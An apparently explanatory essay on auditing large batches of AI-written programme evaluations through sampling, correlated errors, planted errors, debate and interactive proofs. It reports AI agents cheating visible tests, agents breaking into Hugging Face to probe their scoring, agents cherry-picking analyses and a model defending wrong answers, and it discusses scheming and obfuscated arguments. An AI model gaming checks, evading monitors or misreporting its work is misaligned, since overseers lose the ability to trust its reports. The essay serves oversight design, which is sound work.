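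Telling agents how to pass may also do harm. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents worked alone and had no cheat to copy. When they read an extra sentence stating that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated. Among agents who saw an empty team record without that sentence, 4 out of 68 cheated. The auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers would repeat a fifth of their measurements, but not which ones, so they could pass reliably only by measuring the pollution correctly. The ministry can likewise announce that it will compare a random 300 evaluations with payroll records. It would be riskier to announce that it will accept any evaluation with complete footnotes and no missing figures.

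Agents may also try to find out what the check is. The independent evaluator METR investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks. They also wrongly believed that the scoring system would examine how they had reached their results, so they looked for ways to get past that examination.

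In that case the expected check didn't make the agents honest, perhaps because they saw no honest way to get a passing score. The ministry's AI system faces a similar problem when it must state an employment rate for a taxi-driving course but most trainees never answered the survey. If the ministry pays less for an evaluation that leaves the figure blank, or sends it back as incomplete, a threat to check the figures gives the company a reason to make an invented one harder to disprove. The company can afford to leave the figure blank only if the ministry accepts justified blanks at full price.

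## From sound reports to a sound overall conclusion

Even if all 10,000 evaluations are accurate, the finance ministry can still make the wrong decision about whether the training programmes deserve their budget. It won't read the evaluations, only a summary of them, perhaps also written by AI. The reports may share a false assumption, nobody may have evaluated the programmes that failed, or the summary may feature only the favourable results.

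### Ten reports and one assumption

Suppose ten regional reports each conclude that training raised employment, and each conclusion has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. But suppose all ten reports assume that half of the trainees would have found work anyway, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong enough to make every conclusion false. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance that all ten conclusions are false is 10%, the same as for one. The employment figures could still match the payroll records exactly, because the assumption is about what would have happened without the training.

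More generally, let c be the chance that the shared assumption is false and r the chance that a report is wrong for reasons of its own. The chance that all n reports are wrong is

c + (1 − c)rⁿ.

Additional reports shrink only the second term. If c is 1% and each report still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1%, which is 100 million times the chance for independent reports.

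Giving each AI-written report less weight does not adequately protect an official against an error that all the reports share. If the official treats a favourable report as only 1.5 times as likely when training works as when it doesn't, thirty favourable reports still multiply the odds that training works by about 190,000. But if there is a 10% chance that a false assumption makes every report favourable whether or not training works, the correct multiplier cannot exceed 10, however many reports there are. Analysts who priced bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis made a similar mistake when they estimated how loans would default together using data from a period in which house prices had only risen.

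The ministry could ask several AI models whether the conclusion holds, but they may all make the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by Kish's design effect, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, who were themselves divided on many of the items.

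Forecasts can overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the same calculation, the three forecasts were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. If two models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

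p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, this difference would reduce the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Independent errors would give 1%. In the actual data, the share was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs with that classifier, but slightly higher for mixed pairs with another. Choosing more accurate models mattered at least as much as mixing families.

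### Combining evidence about an AI system

Bowkis and colleagues see the same problem in plans to automate AI safety research. That research is supposed to lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). They imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if they all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, and that theory may be false. The assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

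They identify three sources of such links. AI researchers share weights, training data and the biases of the system that scored them in training. Human reviewers share blind spots, and papers share methods and concepts. Some links are easy to see, such as a technique used in two papers, but a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are. For example, suppose three papers are each wrong half the time. Either exactly one is wrong or all three are, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. Any two of the papers are independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth we would expect if all three were independent.

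Links can also appear suddenly. Several papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do so, all of those papers fail together.

A large volume of AI research makes this worse because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and 1,000 papers form 499,500, not counting larger groups. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing ways of splitting a hard judgement into easier ones would solve the problem. A debate between two AI systems combines the parts of an argument by deduction, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain and related estimates. They suggest borrowing from forecasters and safety engineers, who face the same difficulty and sometimes map the dependencies in a network of probabilities. They don't measure how strongly real safety papers depend on each other, so the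 size of the problem is unknown.

One good test of a shared assumption helps every report that relies on it. A lottery for places on a single welding course was too small to measure the course's effect, but the ministry could hold lotteries at 32 randomly chosen courses, each with 50 places and 100 applicants. That would give it 1,600 people with places and 1,600 without, enough for a good chance of detecting an average effect of five points. This kind of experimental feedback makes Carlsmith optimistic about automating some research. However, the ministry would run the lotteries only if someone had noticed the assumption, and the safety researchers can't test their own assumption by releasing a possibly dangerous system.

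### Programmes that nobody evaluated

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors can look for omissions by sampling from a source that would include the missing items. An auditor who suspects that a company has left purchases out of its accounts can sample its later cash payments. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can sample shipping documents.

Suppose the ministry paid for 11,000 programmes, but 1,000 closed early and nobody evaluated them. If all programmes are the same size, and 61% of trainees in the evaluated programmes are in work but only 20% in the others, the true national figure is 57%. If the ministry drew 300 programmes from its payment records instead of from the evaluations on file, about 27 would have no evaluation. If all 300 had one, the rule of three would put the share of funded programmes without one at about 1% or less. Looking for a file takes minutes, so the ministry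 could probably check every programme in its payment records for an evaluation, then trace the trainees from a sample of the programmes without one.

Medical researchers have used such a list to measure selective publication. To get a drug approved in the US, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) used the FDA's files to find 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had reported 22 of them faithfully. Two unsuccessful trials appeared only in a joint article that presented a positive result, and the other six were never published. Checking all 24 published trials would therefore have exposed the two misreported trials but none of the six missing ones.

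The average benefit over placebo, in standard deviations, was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. For older antidepressants the gap was 0.10, and journals had faithfully reported only 4 of 37 unsuccessful trials. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials probably contributed to the improvement, though publicity and lawsuits may also have helped.

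To check the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau compiled a separate list of addresses in a sample of areas, surveyed the people there and matched them to census entries. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), 2.2% of census entries were duplicates or otherwise erroneous, and another 3.4% were statistical stand-ins for people about whom the bureau had too little information. The census also missed 5.8% of people, including 10.5% of Hispanic people and 3.5% of non-Hispanic white people. The bureau could not have measured those omissions by checking the entries alone, though an independent list may itself have gaps.

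The bureau also estimates how many people both counts missed. The basic formula is

total = (number in the first count × number in the second) / number in both.

Suppose the ministry has no complete payment records, but job centres can list 5,500 programmes to which they sent people. If 5,000 of these are among the 10,000 programmes with evaluations, the estimated total is 10,000 × 5,500/5,000, or 11,000. Of the 1,000 programmes without evaluations, 500 would be on the job centres' list and 500 on neither list. The estimate assumes that job centres are as likely to list an unevaluated programme as an evaluated one. If they list half of the evaluated programmes but only a quarter of the others, the true total is 12,000. Small, informal programmes could easily be missing from both lists.

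A complete list of programmes also wouldn't reveal an outcome that nobody measured. A trained welder may have taken a job that another local welder would otherwise have got. The evaluation would correctly count the trainee as employed, but total employment in the town would not have risen.

### A misleading summary without a false sentence

Suppose an AI-written summary states that employment among trainees rose in seven of ten regions. Those seven regions have 40,000 trainees each, and their employment rates rose by one point. The other three have 410,000 trainees in total, and their rates fell by two points. If trainee numbers were the same last year, the national employment rate among trainees fell by about 0.8 points, even though the summary's statement is true.

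An AI system can also select before it writes a report, by trying many analyses and choosing one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. On whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round of analysis, but diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap widened again when the agents chose which result to report.

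Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports. Human experts judged a sample of 40, and 31 of those reports passed with most of the experts who judged them. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 alternatives. Each analysis cost about $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could afford many more attempts.

A reviewer who sees the full record can catch more. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had an AI auditor read the complete logs of 4,946 analyses. It rejected more than half of the analyses in which the agent was told to look for support for a hypothesis, but less than a quarter of the others. Among the analyses that passed, the instructions still shifted the results. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

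Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts and the full spread of results along with the chosen one. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme. Both remedies need a record of what the AI system tried. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out whole research projects, required the systems to log every trial. Such a log can reveal discarded analyses, just as payment records can reveal missing programmes, as long as the AI system can't leave anything out of it.

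### A smaller body of work

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a "compactification", in which an AI agent periodically writes a small number of new research outputs designed to capture what the whole body of work showed. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Better predictions earn a higher score, which developers could train the first agent to improve. People would have much less to read and fewer related results to combine. An AI system could instead pick a few key reports for people to check, but people would then have to trust its judgement about which reports matter.

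For the ministry, the new output might be a ten-page report on which courses work, for whom and in what conditions. A second AI system would use it to predict the employment rate in each of the 10,000 evaluations. These predictions would expose a report that featured only successful programmes, because they would be too high for the rest.

But a high score shows only that the short report matches the evaluations, not that the evaluations are true. If they all share a false assumption, a good compactification will preserve it. An average score also gives little weight to rare exceptions, so a report that omitted the disastrous retraining scheme could still lead to good predictions for the other 9,999 programmes. The ministry would have to give more weight to programmes with large budgets and make sure that the second system wasn't filling gaps with knowledge it shared with the first.

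### Checking the summary itself

An optimist can reply that people can check the whole summary, unlike the batch. If it names 20 programmes, tracing their trainees takes 200 hours, a small part of the 3,000 hours the ministry spends on spot checks. A computer can recalculate the national and regional figures from the evaluations in seconds, and can also compare the 20 featured programmes with the rest. If the 20 average 85% and the batch averages 61%, it is obvious that the 20 were selected for their high figures.

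Together with the payment records, this would catch most of the crude ways to mislead the finance ministry. It would not correct a small bias shared by all the evaluations, which the ministry would have to estimate from its random sample. Reviewers who confirm that employment rose in seven regions must also think to ask about the national figure. The ministry could reduce the risk of such omissions by deciding before the results arrive which figures every summary must include, such as the national change, the number of programmes without evaluations and the results of the largest programmes.

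Even so, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If the summary recommends renewing the budget because 61% of trainees are in work, checking that figure doesn't show what the trainees would have done without training or whether they took jobs from others. The ministry can add those questions once somebody thinks of them. People assessing the safety of a new AI system have a harder task, because there is no list of all the situations in which it might behave dangerously from which to draw a random sample. Any list they make is most likely to omit the situations that nobody has imagined.

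## Ways of checking that make a small sample say more

So far the ministry has mostly chosen its 300 evaluations at random, with each equally likely to be checked. It can learn more from the same 3,000 hours by choosing evaluations more cleverly, or by having someone else look for errors first.

### Grouping reports by the AI system's confidence

Many AI systems can state their confidence in an answer, but these statements are unreliable as probabilities. All eight models that Choi and colleagues tested overestimated their accuracy by 10 to 60 percentage points on the benchmark that combines text with images.

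The ministry can still use the scores to form the groups for a stratified sample. It then estimates the error rate of the batch as

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where each w is a group's share of the batch and each p is the error rate that reviewers found in that group. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the ministry never treats them as probabilities.

Suppose the batch looks like this:

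| Stated confidence | Evaluations | Error rate | Checks in proportion to group size | Checks placed for best precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 1% | 240 | 160 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 10% | 45 | 91 |
| Low | 500 | 40% | 15 | 49 |

The last column follows a rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation, under which the number of checks in a group is proportional to

w × √(p(1 − p)).

Large groups get more checks, and so do groups with error rates near one half, where the result of a single check is hardest to predict. With this allocation, the estimated error rate is typically off by 0.86 percentage points, compared with 1.17 for a simple random sample of 300. A simple random sample would need about 555 checks to be as precise. Reviewers would also find about 30 wrong evaluations instead of 13, which gives them more errors to trace to their causes. They need to weight each group's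 results by its size, because simply dividing 30 by 300 gives an error rate of 10%, more than twice the true 4.3%.

The ministry doesn't know the groups' error rates in advance, so Choi and colleagues suggest checking 10 items in each group first and using the results to allocate the rest of the checks. The ministry should then use the first 10 only as known facts about those 10 evaluations, and estimate the error rate in the rest of the group from the later checks. If a group's first 10 checks find no errors by chance, the group gets few further checks, so pooling all its checks would give those first 10 too much weight.

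The gain can be much smaller than in this example. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions, with 200 checks each. When they allocated checks in proportion to group size, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.46 points. Using perfect knowledge of each group's error rate to allocate the checks would have reduced this only to 2.41 points. A simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points, so grouping helped about as much as 50 extra checks would have. Giving every group the same number of checks nearly doubled the typical error in the estimate, to 4.56 points, because most answers were in one or two groups but many of the checks went to small groups.

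This design helps with the optimist's third premise, that some serious errors will turn up in the sample, but only if the AI system's confidence tends to be lower where it is wrong. It gives less protection against mistakes made with high confidence. If all 160 checks in the high-confidence group find no errors, up to about 150 of those 8,000 evaluations could still be wrong. With 240 such checks, the limit would be about 100.

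### Sending uncertain items to experts

A stratified sample measures the error rate but leaves the unchecked errors in the files. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to remove enough of them to meet a chosen limit. It was designed for labelling large sets of texts or images, and works as follows:

1. An AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
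2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible cut-off, the sample gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the share of the whole set that the model has labelled wrongly with an uncertainty at or below that cut-off.
4. The cut-off becomes the lowest uncertainty at which this limit exceeds the tolerated error, say 5%.
5. Experts label every item at or above the cut-off, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

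With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the final labels are wrong. This holds even though there are thousands of possible cut-offs and some of their upper limits may be too low. Raising the cut-off can only add errors, so the method fails only if the limit is too low at the cut-off where the true share of wrong labels first passes 5%. If the uncertainty scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but experts have to label more items.

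In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether news headlines agreed that global warming is a serious concern, and on its own it got 25% of them wrong. The method met the 5% limit on wrong labels and saved experts 28% of the labelling. A simple rule that sent experts only the headlines with an uncertainty of at least 10% would have saved 63%, but left 10% of the labels wrong. Across the sets of texts and images in the study, the method saved between 14% and 60% of the labelling.

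The 5% limit on errors applies to the average over the whole set. Experts had labelled 72% of the headlines, and the method assumes that experts are always right, so all the remaining errors were among the 28% that GPT-4o labelled. Almost 18% of GPT-4o's labels could therefore be wrong without exceeding the limit. Someone who picks one GPT-4o label has much less assurance that it is right than "95% correct" suggests.

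*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead limits the error rate among the AI labels it accepts. The method compares each label's uncertainty with that of labels known to be wrong, and accepts those that look unusually certain by comparison. On medical exam questions, the largest model tested got 29% wrong. The method accepted 55% of that model's answers, and 9.9% of those were wrong, just within the 10% target. This error rate is also an average, so most of the accepted answers could still be wrong within some group of similar questions.

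Another option is to limit the share of the AI system's errors that nobody reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) does this for decisions that arrive one after another. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a random few of those above it. When a random check finds a confident error, the threshold rises, so experts review more. When an expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. If the random checks cover one confident decision in ten, each error they find counts tenfold, because about nine others probably went unreviewed.

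The three limits can look very different for the same batch. Suppose the ministry could afford to check and correct all 2,000 evaluations with medium or low confidence in the table above, leaving 80 errors among the other 8,000:

| Method | What it limits | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues | Remaining errors ÷ all items | 80/10,000 = 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Remaining errors ÷ accepted AI items | 80/8,000 = 1% |
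| Gibbs and colleagues | Remaining errors ÷ all the AI's errors | 80/430 = 19% |

The last limit is hard to meet when errors are rare. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from its target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n,

where γ is the chance of a random check, η is the size of the threshold's adjustments and n is the expected number of errors. If γ and η are both 0.1, this is about 5 percentage points with 430 errors, but 100 points with 20 errors, so the guarantee is then empty. They offer a version that limits errors as a share of all decisions, which works better when errors are rare.

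With all three methods, finding errors depends less on luck, but the methods set the quality of the result in advance and let the number of checks vary. That suits headlines, which an expert can label in seconds. But checking 2,000 evaluations against payroll records would take 20,000 hours, almost seven times what the ministry has. The methods also assume the expert's verdict is correct, so they depend entirely on the fourth premise, that reviewers recognise errors.

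### Planted cases with known answers

The ministry can test the fourth premise by planting errors. Suppose it takes 40 evaluations it has already verified, changes the figures in them, and mixes them unmarked with 260 real ones. If reviewers catch 24 of the 40, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 43% to 75%. If they find no errors in the 260 real evaluations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(260 × 0.60), or about 1.9%. A cautious ministry would use the low end of the detection range, which gives about 2.7%. The ministry can also plant verified evaluations without changing them, to measure false alarms.

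The measurement is useful only if reviewers can't tell the planted evaluations from real ones. If the planted files have a different format or all arrive on the same day, reviewers will check them more carefully, and the measured rate will be too high. The ministry must also keep a list of the planted evaluations so that no official closes a course because of a made-up figure.

The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. Choi and colleagues likewise assume that cases with known answers are representative of the correct and incorrect work reviewers will see. In the earlier example, most of the errors left after a round of fixes had false explanations. A ministry that planted only plain errors would then measure a detection rate of 90% when the true rate was 23%.

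An experiment with AI reviewers suggests how large such gaps can be. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), one Claude model answered 198 hard science questions and a smaller one cross-examined it. The smaller model accepted unchanged 7 of the 47 wrong answers (15%) that the first model gave on its own. The researchers then told the first model to defend a wrong answer to every question, without warning the reviewer. The reviewer accepted only 6% of those answers, or 9% when the first model was also told that its reviewer was a smaller model and instructed to be convincing.

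One likely reason is that the planted errors covered all 198 questions, including easy ones, while natural errors were mostly on hard ones. Some of the gap may also be chance, since there were only 47 natural errors. But on a much harder set of questions, the same reviewer accepted 32% of natural wrong answers and only 25% of right ones, so a detection rate measured on planted errors in easy cases would have been useless for that set.

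Planting errors can't settle the question for hard-to-check cases. To plant an error in the evaluation of a taxi-driving course, the ministry would first have to know the right figure.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

In all these designs, a rare error can be caught only if it falls in the sample or has a low confidence score. A rival with a reason to look for the disastrous evaluation of the retraining scheme might go straight to it.

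This is the idea behind AI safety via debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. One model writes out every step of a computation. Its rival either accepts the result or points to one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most

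log₂(s) + 3

bits. With a million steps, this is 23 bits. Twenty of them say which step the rival has chosen, and the other three are that step's result and its two inputs. Making the computation a thousand times longer adds only 10 bits. In contrast, 300 random checks would find a single bad step among a million about 0.03% of the time.

The defendant in *Deal Genius* played a similar role by asking for one more search, which found documents the random sample had missed. The ministry could hire a second company and pay it for each error that reviewers confirm. It could also charge that company for each false accusation, to keep it from flooding reviewers with accusations that take 10 hours each to check.

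Using an opponent to look for serious errors can work even when they are rare, but only if the opponent can find them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume rivals with unlimited computing power. A second company without access to payroll records could phone former trainees or ask competing providers, but it might still find nothing wrong with a false 64%. If it reports no errors, the ministry learns something only if the company would probably have found any that existed. The ministry could test this by planting some errors. The two companies must also not collude.

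A dishonest model can get a false claim past even a capable rival by splitting the argument for it into so many steps that the rival can't find the bad one in any reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with this by banning arguments that one small mistake could overturn.

They imagine an AI agent that writes a social science paper and defends an assumption on the grounds that most published papers support it. Suppose it says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption in fact lacks majority support, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misdescribed. The rival picks one at random from those the agent lists as supportive, and its chance of exposing a lie is

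(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

Eleven such picks expose at least one lie more than 95% of the time, however many papers there are. But if the agent says that 50 of 99 papers agree, a single misdescribed paper would reverse the majority, and the rival would have to check all 50. Under the proposed rules, the rival can point this out and win the debate immediately.

An argument can also have several levels, with the claim about each paper resting on further claims. With a 1/4 chance at each of three levels, one run exposes a lie with probability 1/64, so about 190 runs are enough for 95% confidence. If every claim rested on 99 others, there would be 970,299 claims at the bottom level. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without knowing more about how people judge the individual claims. However, some true claims are narrow, and an honest agent can't defend those under these rules.

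The experimental evidence is more modest than the theorems. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, people and AI models judge more accurately after a debate than after questioning a single AI adviser that is wrong half the time. But in experiments where each judge saw only one step of an argument, verdicts on the steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Questioning a single AI system

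*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this assumption may be unrealistic. The alternative is an interactive proof, in which a checker questions a single prover that may be lying and far more capable than the checker.

Zhang and colleagues work out what a person would need for such questioning to justify accepting a claim. In their example, an AI model has drawn up a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions must not overlap". In each round, the organiser picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each round has at least a 1/J chance of picking a violated requirement. Let c be the chance that the organiser carries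 out a check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

q = 1 − c/J.

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q after each pass, and rejects the claim at the first failure. If the organiser accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%, whatever the model answers. The organiser may ask follow-up questions about suspicious entries, but they add to the score only if the organiser also keeps making random picks at a rate fixed in advance.

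The guarantee holds only if the claim is definitely true or false and does not change during the questioning, the list of requirements is complete, and the records are right. The value of c must hold even if the model words its answers to confuse the organiser. Someone also has to justify that value, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any people.

Questioning also doesn't make a rare error easier to find. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passes. The theory guarantees a true claim's survival only if the organiser gets all 332 right, and the chance of that, 0.9³³², is practically zero. If the ministry treated each of its 10,000 evaluations as a requirement, it would need about 30,000 checks, the same number as before.

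A checker needs far fewer rounds of questioning if a random question is likely to expose any error. For example, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a method for checking the product of two large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a model states that A times B is C. The checker picks a random half or so of C's columns, adds them up, and compares the total with the one A and B imply, which is quick to calculate. If even one number in C is wrong, its column is selected half the time, and the totals then don't match. The probability that five rounds all miss an error is at most 1/32.

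Zhang and colleagues compare this with multiplying the matrices by hand. At the human error rates they assume, five quick checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, versus 6.2% for the full multiplication. A person is more likely to make a mistake in one long calculation than in all of the short ones.

### Proofs in which errors spread

The columns of a matrix make an error show up in many different totals. Probabilistically checkable proofs extend this to any logical argument. In 1992, computer scientists proved that anyone with a correct mathematical proof can rewrite it in a longer format that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, anything presented as its proof fails at least half the time, so ten independent tests miss it less than once in a thousand.

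Encoding a proof as a table of a polynomial's values spreads a local mistake across most of the table. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less have the same value at no more than 100 points. Suppose we take 101 numbers, find the polynomial of degree 100 or less that passes through them, and make a table of its values at 10,000 points. If someone changes one of the 101 numbers, at least 9,900 of the values in the table change. A reader who compares one random value with the correct one therefore has at least a 99% chance of noticing the change. The full method needs further random tests to confirm that the table comes from a polynomial and that the encoded argument follows the rules of logic.

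An error in an ordinary report can leave everything else unchanged. If one evaluation gives 64% instead of 44%, the rest of its text can stay the same and the other 9,999 evaluations are unaffected, so someone reading any other page can't notice the error.

Rewriting the evaluations in the special format wouldn't solve this. The proof could show that 64% follows correctly from the survey file, but it would pass every test even if the file were wrong. Copying Freivalds wouldn't help either. The ministry would have to compare the reported total of trainees in work across a random half of the evaluations with the true total, and it could know the true total for any random half only if it had already traced the trainees.

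*How to Avoid Debate* deals with computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement or the web. Earlier interactive proofs with a single prover don't carry over to these computations, but the paper gives proofs that work in two cases. In the first, the outside source has the mathematical structure of a low-degree polynomial, which payroll records lack. In the second, the final answer stays the same even if a small share of the source's replies are wrong. The second case is more promising for the ministry, because a national average or a clear majority can hold despite a few errors.

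### Why election audits need so few ballots

A small sample can prove a lot when the answer has such a margin, as election audits show. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the machine's record. They continue until the sample makes it very unlikely that the machine count has the wrong winner, and if the evidence never gets that strong, they count all the ballots by hand. The "risk limit" is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. Candès and colleagues liken their method to these audits because both collect expert verdicts until the result meets a standard fixed in advance.

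Suppose a machine counts a million ballots and reports that one candidate beat the other by 600,000 to 400,000. For the true result to be a tie or a defeat, the machine must have misread at least 100,000 ballots. If 29 randomly drawn ballots all match its record, the chance that so many misread ballots went unnoticed is 0.9²⁹, which is below 5%. Closer results need more ballots:

| Reported result | Misread ballots needed to change the winner or cause a tie | Matching ballots needed for a 5% risk limit |
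|---|---|---|
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 520,000 to 480,000 | 20,000 | 149 |
| 500,050 to 499,950 | 50 | about 58,000 |

The audit certifies only who won. After 29 matches, the machine could still have misread tens of thousands of ballots. The auditors can work out from the margin how many errors there could be without changing the winner.

The ministry could ask a similarly narrow question. Suppose the finance ministry will renew the budget if at least 55% of trainees are in work, and the figure from the evaluations is 61%. If all programmes are the same size, the true figure is below 55% only if the evaluations are more than six points too high on average. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, as before, 50 checks would measure the average gap with a standard error of 1.4 points. An average gap near zero in those 50 would show that the threshold was met, even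 if hundreds of individual evaluations were badly wrong.

But election officials have a paper record of every vote, marked by the voter, and can compare a ballot with the machine's record in minutes. When a ballot is missing, they count it against the reported winner. The ministry's reviewers were unable to check one in five of the evaluations they drew. If the ministry applied the same rule and assumed that nobody in those programmes was in work, the national figure would drop from 61% to 49%, eliminating the six-point margin.
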